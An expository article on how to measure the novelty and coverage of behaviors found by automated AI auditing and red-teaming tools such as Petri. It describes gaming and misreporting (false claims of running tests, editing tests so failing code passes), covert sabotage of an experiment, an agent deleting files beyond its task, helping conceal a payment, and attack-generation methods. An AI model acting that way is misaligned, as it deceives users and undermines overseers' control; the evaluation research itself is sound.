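# Measuring the Novelty and Coverage of Automatically Discovered Model Behaviors

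## How automated searches find behaviors, and what would be counted

Automated behavior discovery uses one AI system to look for unwanted or surprising behavior in another. The system under study is usually a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to write replies. In many products, it also runs software and edits files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that a model's potential behaviors are far too numerous and complex for people to test by hand. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and others now use automated systems for part of the work, and a single exercise can return thousands of transcripts.

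Readers of these reports will want to know whether each one describes a new kind of behavior or rewords a known one, and how much the search has missed. The answers matter for safety commitments in which a developer lists in advance the behaviors that would require it to act, because such a commitment does not cover unlisted behaviors. If searches keep finding unlisted behaviors, or would if they ran longer, the list protects less than it seems to.

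### The search loop

The target model is the model whose behavior is being studied. The searcher is the automated system, usually another language model with tools, that tries inputs on the target and records what happens.

A full search runs as a loop. The searcher proposes a scenario, such as a user with a problem, a folder of files and an opening message. The target responds, sometimes over dozens of turns. A judge model, a language model with scoring instructions, then rates the transcript. If the target did something notable and a check confirms it, the search stores the case as a finding. The searcher consults the stored findings before it proposes the next scenario, either to try more of what worked or to try something else.

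Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, is an open-source system that carries out most of this loop. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. By the time of the handover, Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In Petri, a researcher begins the proposal by writing a seed instruction, a short text in plain English that describes a situation and what to try in it. The searcher, which Anthropic calls the auditor, works out the details. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes an example in which the searcher must play a user near the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support the user's destructive plans. The searcher gives the target an ordinary system message, then writes as someone who has been awake for two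 days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the searcher can roll the conversation back to an earlier point, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the searcher remembers the abandoned branch.

When the conversation ends, the judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on several dimensions and cites the messages that support each score. For the Nevada conversation, a typical result might be 6 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 4 for concerning behavior and 1 for awareness of being tested.

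People also do the last part of the loop, sorting the transcripts by score, reading the most interesting ones and rewriting the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) says this is because models of the time were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations once a person had framed the task.

Rahn, Qi and colleagues automated this step in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026). Their search looks for kinds of ordinary user query that lead a model to break one of 12 principles, such as a rule against sexism. One of their two algorithms keeps a pool of the highest-scoring queries. In each round, a language model reads the pool and describes what the best queries have in common. The algorithm then draws new queries, some from variations on that description and some from randomly chosen descriptions. In every setting they tested, this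 algorithm found worse violations than random sampling with the same number of queries. But the score measures how badly a reply breaks a given principle, so the pool steers the search toward stronger cases of a listed violation. A reply that is strange in a way none of the 12 principles mentions would score little or nothing.

### What fixed dimensions register

Anthropic's published pilot with Petri ran 111 seeds against 14 target models. Five models each served as the searcher, producing 555 transcripts per target and 7,770 in total. The same five models each judged every transcript, which gave each target 2,775 scores on each dimension. The seeds aimed at behaviors that already had names, including deception, sycophancy, self-preservation and reward hacking (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose).

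Scoring also uses named behaviors. *Scorer*, a page of Petri's documentation, lists 36 default dimensions with a one-line definition of each, including blackmail, leaking information, and refusing harmless requests. If a target attempts blackmail, the transcript should get a high score on that dimension, and a researcher who sorts by it will find the transcript within seconds.

Petri can find behaviors that have no dimension of their own, but only through its catch-all dimensions. "Needs attention" covers anything that warrants attention for any reason, and others cover bizarre turns of conversation and unexpected initiative. A 7 for "needs attention" doesn't identify the kind of behavior, so somebody has to read the transcript and name it.

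The judge must also detect something odd, and it scores one audit at a time. If a model gives some customers worse help than others, each conversation alone may look like a slightly weak answer to a reasonable question. A researcher could write a seed in which the searcher plays one customer, rolls back and plays the other, so that the judge gets both answers together, but only if the researcher had already thought of the behavior.

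Users can add their own dimensions, and the default sets have changed a little. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a version with 38 dimensions and more than 170 seeds. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a companion tool that writes the scenarios automatically. Because this tool starts from a description of a behavior, such as sycophancy, it adds scenarios for behaviors that have already been named but does not identify new ones.

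### Triggers, findings and categories

In a search report, "behavior" can mean the input that triggered a response, a single instance of that response, or the general type of response. Counts of these three can differ enormously.

The trigger is the input, or the feature of the input, that brings out the behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of how models draw the wrong lessons from their training data, includes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rebuts a user who has stated a true fact. Some feature of the prompt sets off the rebuttal, whether or not the model knows that the statement is true. A search that found fifty such features would have found fifty triggers for one behavior. Rahn and colleagues' "categories" are also categories of query, so they describe triggers. They found, for example, that a question about the future of technology is far more likely to produce talk of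 AI supremacy if the user writes in Chinese and asks for a sequential list. A second wording with the same result would not add to the list of things the model does wrong.

One trigger can also produce quite different behaviors. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to place OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional startup founder who is hiding from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run of this scenario, the model helped him hide the payment by removing it from the asset file at his request. In another, it passed facts from his files to a lawyer and, although he had told it to stop acting, warned investors not to rely on his notice.

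A finding is one recorded and confirmed case of the target behaving in a notable way. Confirmation matters because judge models are noisy. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic had the same judge score transcripts twice, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. A borderline transcript may therefore pass once and fail the next time.

A behavior category is a group of findings that someone counts as the same kind of behavior. Another scenario from Lynch and colleagues shows how the number of categories depends on who is counting. The target works as a research agent in a fictional AI project and has objected to an experiment that is about to run. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times per model, and a judge model put each run into one outcome category. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs and openly in eight more.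 The secret runs count as 11 findings in one category, covert sabotage. But the model edited configuration files in some runs, and in others it replaced the experiment's data with zeros or rewrote production code. An engineer who has to block each of these methods might well count three categories.

The grain is how finely behaviors are divided into categories. The same 11 findings form one category at a coarse grain and three at a finer one, and reading the transcripts does not settle which grain is right. A report of "three new behaviors" therefore means little unless it also states the grain.

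### An invented example

Suppose a developer keeps a list of three known categories of behavior: telling users what they want to hear, claiming to have done work that was not done, and tampering with tests. A search of its model then returns the six findings below, which are invented.

| Finding | What the target model did | Place on the known list |
|---|---|---|
| A | It called a student's wrong proof correct | Telling users what they want to hear |
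| B | It called a cook's wrong conversion correct | Telling users what they want to hear |
| C | It said it ran tests that it did not run | Claiming work that was not done |
| D | It said it read a file that it could not open | Arguable |
| E | It edited a test so that failing code passes | Tampering with tests |
| F | It gave weaker help to users who work for a rival firm | None |

B is the same behavior as A, but the trigger is now set in a kitchen. A measure that compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts) may well count B as new because the subject has changed.

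D is harder to classify. Reading the file was part of the job and the model claimed to have done it, which fits the second category on the list. But Petri's default dimensions separate deceiving the user from hallucinating inputs that the target never received, so someone using those dimensions could put C under deception and D under hallucination. Whether D is new depends on how finely the list divides behaviors, and two careful people could disagree about it even if both read the transcript correctly.

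F doesn't match any entry on the list at any reasonable level of detail. It also shows up only when someone compares conversations, so a judge that reads them one at a time could easily miss it.

### Novelty, diversity and coverage

Novelty is how much a finding differs in kind from everything in a reference set, which may consist of earlier findings, published texts or a list of categories. Diversity is how much the findings in one set differ from each other, regardless of what was already known. Coverage is the share of all possible findings that have been found, so it can't be calculated until someone defines what counts as a possible finding.

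The invented findings show how easily diversity, coverage and novelty can diverge. A search that returned only A, C and E would have high diversity, with one finding from each of three categories, and would cover the whole known list, but none of its findings would be novel against that list. Another search might return F and four more cases of weak help for the rival firm's staff, each on a different topic. All five would be novel against the list, but they would hardly differ from each other and would cover none of the three listed categories. Novelty also changes as the reference set grows. Once the developer adds F to the set, the other four cases become repeats, while the diversity of the five does not change.

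Coverage depends on which categories are counted. A, C and E cover all three categories on the developer's list. They cover three of four if F's category is added, and three of five if D also counts as its own category. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave, as a comprehensive view of the system's entire "harm surface", and notes that practitioners call this view coverage. All the candidates in the example can be listed, but nobody has an inventory of the harm surface. The paper also reports a criticism that in-house testing favors the harm classes developers have drawn up over those users would name. If so, a search may look complete to the people who wrote the list but to nobody else. Without an inventory, one can still estimate the missing mass, which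 is the probability that the next finding belongs to a category not yet seen.

A search's results also depend on its instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, held the attacking model and its method fixed and changed only the instructions. They rewrote five real sets of red-teaming instructions for three domains of harm at three levels of precision, which gave 45 versions, and used them to launch 22,500 attacks on five target models. Changing the domain of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. They conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". The experiment supports a somewhat narrower claim, because it measured how often attacks succeeded and did not count distinct kinds of harm, and an average over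 three domains is rough. The claim that an exercise cannot rule out harms it never asked about is persuasive, but it rests on argument rather than on this experiment.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) brought the number of seeds to 181 and warns that Petri's absolute scores also depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out the behavior being scored. Anthropic calls this mix of seeds largely arbitrary. A low average for blackmail may therefore mean that the model is well behaved or that too few seeds invite blackmail. Anthropic also wrote that the 111 scenarios in the original pilot were not enough to explore many possible edge cases.

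## Novelty as distance between texts

The most direct way to check whether a finding is new is to measure how far its text is from the texts of earlier findings. If a search has returned a hundred reports of false claims about test runs, the next such report should be close to them, and a report of an unrelated behavior should be far away.

Distance measures take little compute. Comparing every pair among 10,000 findings takes about 50 million comparisons, but once each text has an embedding, each comparison takes only a few hundred multiplications. Distance measures also need no labels or list of known categories, so a kind of behavior that nobody has named can still register as distant from everything else. Their results are repeatable, unlike a judge model's scores. Developers can also compute a distance for every input the searcher writes while the search is still running, and use it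 as a reward to train the searcher to move away from what it has already tried.

All of this helps only if texts that lie far apart describe different kinds of behavior.

### Four formulas

Self-BLEU counts shared wording. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences in one text also occur in a set of reference texts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, define it for a set of texts V as

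$$\text{Self-BLEU}(V) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V} \text{BLEU}(t,\; V \setminus \{t\})$$

Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of each text in a set against all the others. A lower value means a more diverse set. A larger set gives each text more chances to match something, so raw values from searches of different sizes are hard to compare. Lee and colleagues handle this by drawing 100 random subsets of the same size from each set and averaging their scores.

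Because Self-BLEU works on words, a paraphrase with fresh vocabulary counts as a different text. Embeddings are meant to fix this. The usual comparison between two embeddings is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Cosine distance, written d, is 1 minus that similarity. The mean pairwise distance of n texts is

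$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

This describes the diversity of a set. To score the novelty of a single finding x, one needs a reference set R, and the natural choice is the distance to whichever earlier text lies closest:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \min_{r \in R} d(x, r)$$

Some versions average the distances to the k closest texts. Averaging each text's distance to its nearest neighbor in its own set similarly gives a measure of the set's diversity.

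The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. The calculation starts from a table of all pairwise similarities and divides every entry by n. It then takes the table's eigenvalues, numbers that show how much of the set lies along each of several independent directions. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as the shares λ in an entropy formula:

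$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 when all the texts are identical and n when no two have anything in common.

Suppose findings A and B from the previous section (the wrong proof and the wrong conversion) have a similarity of 0.9, and finding F (the weaker help for a rival firm's staff) has a similarity of 0 to both. The eigenvalues are then about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03, and the Vendi score is about 2.16, which seems a fair description of two behaviors and a slight variation.

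Suppose someone rewrites the report of B until its similarity to A falls to 0.5. The eigenvalues become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the score rises to about 2.75, although no behavior has changed. Replacing B with a finding unrelated to the other two would have raised the score to 3, so rewording alone produced about 70% of the increase that an actual discovery would have produced.

| Measure | B is an exact copy of A | Similarity of A and B is 0.9 | Similarity of A and B is 0.5 | Unrelated finding in place of B |
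|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Average distance to nearest neighbor | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Vendi score | 1.89 | 2.16 | 2.75 | 3.00 |

The other two embedding measures also rise when B is only reworded, though by a smaller share (about 44%) of the increase a new finding would produce. Real embeddings seldom give similarities of exactly 0, so the exact shares aren't reliable, but the direction of the error doesn't depend on them.

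### From a statistic to a training reward

Researchers first used these measures to describe what a search had found. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write test inputs that would draw unsafe replies, and compared the diversity of the results using Self-BLEU on equal-sized samples. This kind of training tends to make a model repeat the inputs that succeed. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *DiveR-CT* that the 2022 approach reduced diversity and produced models whose test inputs were nearly deterministic.

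Lee and colleagues then made Self-BLEU part of the search. To choose the next input, their system estimates how offensive the target's reply to each candidate will be and subtracts a Self-BLEU penalty, computed over the candidate and the successful inputs so far. Against BlenderBot-3B, a chat model, one version found more than three times as many successful inputs as the baselines within 20,000 queries, and those inputs scored higher on diversity. But the diversity score also uses Self-BLEU, which the search was designed to minimize, so the result shows that the search varied its wording as intended.

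In 2024, Hong and colleagues added an embedding term to the reward in a method called curiosity-driven red teaming. The term gave the searcher a higher reward when a new input had a low average similarity to everything it had written before. Zhao and colleagues point out that averaging lets the searcher repeat itself and still get nearly the full reward. Suppose the history holds 1,000 inputs on one theme, and the searcher writes one on an unrelated theme, at a distance of 1 from all of them. If it then writes the same input a hundred more times, the average distance falls from 1 but stays above 0.9, because the 1,000 old inputs outweigh the copies.

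They fix this by comparing a new input only with its k nearest neighbors in the history. With k set to 1, the second copy has a distance of 0 and gets no novelty reward. This is a better measure of novelty, because one earlier case is enough to make a finding old. They also now reward all replies past a set harmfulness threshold equally, which leaves the searcher free to look for variety.

Both methods also need a check against gibberish. Nonsense lies far from every sensible sentence, so a reward based only on distance would favor it. Hong and colleagues subtracted a gibberish penalty from the reward, and Zhao and colleagues made readability a constraint. Neither fix deals with fluent rewording, which passes any test of readability.

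Current work still relies on the same tools. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to vary up to 150 test prompts by imagining different people writing them, such as a yoga instructor or a political strategist. It reports a diversity score for the prompts and two embedding distances that measure how far each prompt has moved. An imagined person adds a tone of voice and a situation, and an embedding may reflect both, so the distance can be large even when the underlying request is not new. A second group of methods avoids this problem by filling a grid of listed risk categories, so these methods depend on which categories are listed.

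### Variety, balance and disparity

The choice of formula matters when novelty is measured as distance. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 embedding-based measures into four families: those that combine pairwise distances, those that describe the shape of the cloud of points, those that describe the distribution of the points (including the Vendi score), and those that build a graph over the texts. It then tests all 21 on a benchmark called EmbDivBench.

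The benchmark separates three meanings of diversity. Variety is the number of categories in a set, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. A set of discovered behaviors has high variety if it contains many kinds of behavior, but it still has low balance if nearly all the findings are flattery, and low disparity if the kinds are all slight variations on lying.

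Every test set contained 10,000 items. For each component, Su and colleagues built five sets in which only that component increased from one set to the next. To test variety, for example, they raised the number of categories from 10 to 50 in steps of 10. For disparity, they kept 50 categories but drew them from 10 broad domains, then 20, and so on up to 50. They scored each measure on how well it ordered the five sets, with a rank correlation of 1 for a perfect ordering. They ran the tests first on artificial points and then on Wikipedia sentences, using the article's topic as the category.

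Mean pairwise distance, the most common measure in earlier work, did poorly. Its average correlation on Wikipedia sentences was about half that on artificial points. The Vendi score and two other measures beat it on all three components, in both kinds of data. Graph entropy, which measures how evenly each text's distances to the others are spread, did best on real text, with an average of 0.88 against 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance.

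An idealized example suggests why mean pairwise distance fails as a measure of variety. Suppose items in the same category are identical and items in different categories are at distance 1. With 10 equally sized categories, the mean pairwise distance is about 0.90, and with 50 it is about 0.98. Noise in real text can easily hide a difference of 0.08. The Vendi score, by comparison, rises from 10 to 50.

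Disparity was the hardest component to measure in both kinds of data. This is a problem for behavior searches, because whether a finding differs in kind from the known ones is largely a question of disparity. Six measures ordered the sets almost perfectly for all three components on artificial points, but none did on Wikipedia sentences. No measure responded to only one component, so one can't tell from a rise in a single score whether a search has found more kinds of behavior or just spread its findings more evenly over the old ones.

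The results also depended on the embedding model. With one model, mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance. With a second it was reasonable on both, and with a third it was strong on balance but weak on variety. An embedding model trained to detect writing style missed differences in topic.

EmbDivBench is also limited as a test of behavioral novelty because its categories on real text are topics. A measure scores well if it separates sentences about prisons from sentences about mathematics. Findings A and B are the same behavior, but one is about a proof and the other is about a recipe. A measure that did perfectly on EmbDivBench could therefore be the one most likely to count B as new.

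### Comparison with human ratings

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, propose a newer measure and compare it with people's judgments. To calculate PLDiv, one can picture a ball growing around each text's point in the embedding space. When two balls touch, their texts join into one group, and the process continues until everything is connected. Groups that stay separate for longer indicate a more diverse set. In its basic form, PLDiv equals

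$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{e} w(e)^2$$

where the sum runs over the links of the shortest network that connects all the points, and w(e) is the length of a link.

An exact copy adds a link of length 0, so it leaves PLDiv unchanged, which is the right treatment of a repeated finding. The Vendi score handles copies less well. A and F alone score 2, but adding an exact copy of A lowers the score to 1.89 because the set becomes less balanced. PLDiv also gives less credit for rewording. With cosine distances, reducing the similarity of A and B from 0.9 to 0.5 gives about 24% of the gain from an unrelated finding, compared with 70% for the Vendi score. With straight-line distances between embeddings of equal length, PLDiv's share rises to 44%, so this advantage depends on the choice of distance, which few readers of a search report would notice.

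To compare PLDiv with human judgment, Ba and colleagues used an existing collection of sets of ten short texts, which people had rated for diversity on a five-point scale. The collection had 200 rated sets for each of three writing tasks. PLDiv predicted the ratings consistently well for completing a three-word prompt and replying in a dialogue, but less well for completing a story. In the story task, 58.1% of the sets contained exact duplicates, and the ratings closely followed the number of unique texts. People gave lower ratings to sets with repeated texts, but PLDiv ignored the repeats. When Ba and colleagues removed the duplicates, PLDiv's correlation with the ratings improved.

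This supports using such measures to estimate how varied a set of short texts seems to a reader. It is weaker evidence that they can measure how varied behaviors are, because the raters judged replies and story endings, and two reports of the same misconduct may well seem varied to a reader.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether a measure detects differences in kind. They took 90 problems, nearly all from olympiad mathematics, each with two different worked solutions, and replaced steps in the second solution with paraphrases of the matching steps in the first, until the intermediate steps differed only in wording. A good measure of difference in kind should have dropped sharply, but the Vendi score fell by only 4.2% and basic PLDiv by 9.0%. The share of distinct words, a measure of word variety, rose slightly. Self-BLEU, inverted so that higher means more diverse,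 fell by 17.9%, but the direction was consistent in only 66 of the 90 problems, compared with 88 for the Vendi score.

A second form of PLDiv, which detects loops in the data, fell by 59.5%. Two solutions form a loop when they start from the same question, take different routes and arrive at the same answer, and the loop closes as the routes become alike. The result is impressive, but it depends on knowing which steps belong together and on a shared start and end, and search findings usually have neither.

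### Perplexity as a sign of novelty

A different approach compares a text with what a language model would have been likely to write. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Used this way, the model itself takes the place of a reference set.

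Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use both kinds of evidence. They train one language model to play two roles, an attacker that writes prompts and a defender that answers them, so that each role keeps adapting to the other. They then compare the trained attacker with the base model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. Embedding diversity rose from 0.832 to 0.866, and the perplexity of the attacks, as measured by the base model, rose from 8.6 to 20.0. They conclude that the trained attacker has learned genuinely novel strategies. (Their main text attributes the 8.6 to an attacker trained against a fixed defender, while the table attributes it to the base model. The table's version is used here.)

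Both figures could rise for other reasons. The most basic is that the baseline of 8.6 is the base model's perplexity on its own output, which tends to be low. Text by almost any other author would score higher, including the same requests written by a person in a different style. Training makes a model's output differ from the base model's, so some rise in perplexity is almost guaranteed, whatever the model has learned.

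Style could account for much of the rest. Rare words, ornate phrasing and slightly incoherent sentences all raise perplexity, and if they vary from one prompt to the next, they can spread out the embeddings too. In one of the study's examples, the trained attacker turned a harmless question about what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia into one about which "cryptic prophecy" had triggered the civil war. The new question would have high perplexity under most language models, but it doesn't seem to use a new strategy.

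In a separate check on training runs that started from the same base model, 7.2% of the sampled outputs were refusals to write an attack. A model altered so that it rarely refuses may assign refusals a low probability, in which case any left in the sample used to calculate perplexity would have raised the figure.

The two figures also do not always rise together. A second version of the attacker, trained partly on ordinary helpful answers as well, had a higher perplexity of 24.7 but a slightly lower diversity of 0.863, so the two figures cannot both track new strategies. Perplexity seems better read as distance from the base model and diversity as spread within the set, with no necessary link between them. The gain in diversity is also modest, since the base model already scored 0.832. Much of the spread was probably already in the seed prompts, because the attacker rewrites them and earns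 a reward when the rewritten prompt keeps the seed's harmful or harmless character.

Liu and colleagues have better evidence that self-play produces more varied attacks. They had GPT-4o classify about 250 attacks from each of two attackers using a published list of 35 strategies. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single strategy in 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker used its most frequent strategy in 29.8%, and its effective number of strategies was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker. Simple rewording wouldn't easily produce this difference. But all 35 strategies were known in advance, so the result shows diversity but cannot show novelty.

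As a control, one could ask an unrelated model to paraphrase the base model's own attacks, keeping the strategy fixed, and then measure diversity and perplexity again. If the paraphrases also reached a perplexity of about 20, the original figure would be weak evidence about strategy.

### Which text to measure

All of these red-teaming studies compute distances between inputs, which measures how varied the triggers are. This is useful for training a model against many phrasings, but it can mislead when counting behaviors. The inputs behind A and B are far apart because their subjects differ. The inputs behind F might be almost identical, with two customers asking the same question and only the name of their employer changed. Input distances would then mark the repeated behavior as new and miss the new one.

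Comparing responses works better for A and B. Both replies probably tell the user that the answer is right, perhaps with some praise, so their embeddings should be close together. But comparing responses can't identify what is new in finding C, in which the target model claimed to have run tests that it had not run, however good the embedding is. The sentence "I ran the tests and they all passed" can be true or false depending on what the model did beforehand, but the distance between the two cases is 0 because the words are the same. Single responses also don't reveal F.

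One could embed the whole transcript, which would include the missing test run. But most of a long transcript is scenario (the fictional company, the files, the user's story), so two runs of the same scenario would have similar embeddings even if the target model behaved quite differently in them. EmbDivBench doesn't address this, since Su and colleagues tested only single sentences and left longer texts to future work.

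The remaining option is a short summary of the behavior, like the entries in the table of invented findings, and it is probably the best choice. A summary can mention things that no single message shows, and it is about as long as the texts on which the measures have been tested. But for thousands of findings, a language model will have to write the summaries. If its instructions say to leave out the subject matter, A and B both become "called a user's wrong answer correct" and count as one behavior. If the summaries keep the student and the cook, the similarity between A and B may fall to 0.5. The instructions therefore determine how finely behaviors are distinguished before anyone computes a distance, and what counts as the same behavior depends on the model that writes the summaries.

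## Novelty as a language model's judgment

A developer can tell a language model which differences in meaning count when it judges whether two findings are the same kind of behavior. Embeddings don't offer this control. If the developer instructs the judge model to ignore the subject, it can count the wrong proof (finding A) and the cook's wrong conversion (finding B) as one behavior. The developer can also set how broadly a behavior is defined, for example by writing that falsely claiming to have run a test and falsely claiming to have read a file are one behavior, which would settle the status of finding D.

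A judge given the whole transcript can also check whether a target that claims to have run tests actually ran any. It can give reasons, which a person can read and dispute. Distances between summaries already depend on the model that writes the summaries, so asking a model directly may add little risk.

### Automated Capability Discovery

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a search in which a language model judges novelty. The search looks for tasks that a model can or can't do, but the same procedure could collect examples of misconduct. In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o was the searcher, the target and the judge of novelty.

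The search starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round, the searcher sees one earlier task in full and summaries of several others, and is told to propose the next "interestingly new" task. It writes a short Python program that contains two versions of the task, instructions for the target, and a scoring rule. It can revise the program up to five times. Between revisions it sees how the target did, which helps it fix mistakes and adjust the difficulty.

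The system then embeds a short description of the task, including the capability it measures, its estimated difficulty and whether the target succeeded. It retrieves the five stored tasks with the closest embeddings. GPT-4o compares the new task with these five and gives a yes-or-no judgment on whether it is interestingly new and belongs in the archive. The prompt suggests considering the novelty of the subject area, the difficulty, the capabilities measured and whether the target succeeded.

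After 5,000 rounds, at a total cost of about $450, the search had accepted 1,330 tasks. A clustering algorithm sorted them into 25 groups by their positions on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, and GPT-4o named each group. The judge's decisions determined the number of accepted tasks, but the number of groups depends on distances on the map and a minimum cluster size of 16 tasks. Every task was assigned to a cluster, so any kind of task with only a few examples must have joined a larger one. The biggest cluster, with 185 tasks, is named "Creative generation, logic puzzles, and computational reasoning", which sounds like a mixture.

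Lu and colleagues also surveyed people who had experience with language models. Each participant saw a task and the target's answer, then judged whether the task made sense, how hard it was, whether the target had succeeded and whether the result was surprising. Participants found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their judgments of the answers mostly agreed with the automated scoring, with an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 is 1 when there are no false positives or false negatives). But Lu and colleagues did not ask them whether a task differed from any other task. The survey therefore supports the claim that the tasks are sensible and the scoring is mostly right, but the claim that 1,330 of the tasks are new depends on GPT-4o's answers.

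GPT-4o may have been generous in those answers. The prompt lists subject area as a factor, so the judge can legitimately say yes to a task because it has moved from a proof to a recipe. Lu and colleagues also ran the search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the searcher, and GPT-4o, still the judge of novelty, accepted 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters. At least nine of the clusters, with 633 tasks in total, have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. Lu and colleagues describe Sonnet's tasks as more creative and interdisciplinary, but GPT-4o may also tend to accept a familiar task when it has an exotic subject. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

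The acceptance rate has a similar problem. After 5,000 rounds, the judge still accepted about 20% of proposals, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the search had not exhausted GPT-4o's capabilities. But a judge that wrongly accepted one in five repeats would also give a rate of 20%, even if no new capabilities were left to find.

### Interesting and new

The phrase "interestingly new" comes from research on open-endedness, which studies algorithms that keep producing new things without a fixed goal. *OMNI* (2023) argues that nobody has written down what makes a task interesting, but that models trained on huge amounts of human text have picked up people's sense of it, so a learning system can use the models' judgment to choose what to try next. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), which writes simulated environments in code, uses the same kind of archive check as Lu and colleagues. A model could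 not read the whole archive at once, so the system retrieves the most similar stored tasks and has the model compare the new task with those.

OMNI-EPIC's judge decides whether a task is interesting, which can mean novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. That makes sense for generating good training tasks, but it's a problem for counting behaviors, because the judge might accept a vivid new case of flattery and reject a dull case of an unknown behavior, such as Finding F, the slightly weaker help for a rival firm's staff.

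### Three ways to ask

In the archive check, a language model judges whether a finding is new by comparing it with five neighbors from the archive. This takes only one model call per finding. But a repeat mistakenly added to the archive stays there, and near-copies of one finding can later make up all five neighbors, which excludes more useful comparisons.

A developer can instead ask the judge whether two findings are the same. This is the most precise question and the easiest for a person to check, but 10,000 findings form about 50 million pairs, and each pair needs its own answer. If the judge wrongly answers "same" for one in every 1,000 pairs of different findings, it creates about 50,000 false links, an average of ten per finding. If those links are scattered at random and the developer puts linked findings in one category, nearly all 10,000 findings end up in the same category. The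 judge's answers may also be inconsistent. It could match a false claim about tests with a false claim about a file, match the second claim with a guess about the file's contents, and still call the first claim and the guess different.

The third option is to have the judge sort a whole set into groups, which makes it easier to keep the groups at a similar level of detail. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this for a kind of thematic coding, which means labeling recurring patterns in a body of material. The paper's system, AutoElicit, rewrites harmless requests to agents that operate a desktop computer, keeping the requests harmless, until the agent does damage that the user did not want.

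GPT-5 summarized each successful run, including how the request had changed and why the change might have led to harm. It drew up categories from a first batch of summaries, then worked through the rest in small batches, assigning each run to an existing category or adding a new one. Finally, it merged categories that seemed to share a root cause into clusters. It sorted the 87 runs for Claude Opus 4.5 into 30 categories, which it merged into 13 clusters. The 437 runs for Claude Haiku 4.5 yielded 99 categories and 29 clusters.

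In this procedure, earlier runs shape the categories available to later ones, so a different order could produce a different list. People had verified that the 87 Opus runs were harmful, but Jones and colleagues report no human check of the categories.

The clusters also depend partly on what triggers the behavior. The largest one for Opus, with 31 runs, covers requests for a tidy result. In one of these, the agent was asked to merge two spreadsheets and then clean up the desktop, and it deleted the original spreadsheets. Two other clusters cover requests to clean up before starting a task and requests to make two locations match exactly, and in both the agent also deleted too much. Someone counting behaviors might count all three clusters as one behavior, destroying data that the task did not require the agent to touch. Grouping partly by trigger suits Jones and colleagues' purpose, which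 was to find out which kinds of request are risky, but it doesn't mean that Opus has 13 kinds of bad behavior.

### New relative to an earlier model

None of these questions has an answer key. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an earlier version of the same model as the reference set. A behavior is new if the modified model shows it more than the original did.

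Their method groups prompts by topic and collects answers to the same prompts from both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one statement of how the two models differ. A second language model then receives the statement, a prompt that wasn't used to write it, and one answer to that prompt. It isn't told which model wrote the answer, and it gives a score from 0 to 100 for which model's described behavior the answer fits better. This score can be checked, because the researchers know which model wrote the answer.

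If the statement describes a real difference, one model's scores should tend to be higher than the other's. Pope and colleagues check this with a Mann–Whitney test, then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for running many tests, which is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted statements to 5%. They also report the AUC, the probability that the scores put a random pair of answers, one from each model, in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores order the answers no better than chance.

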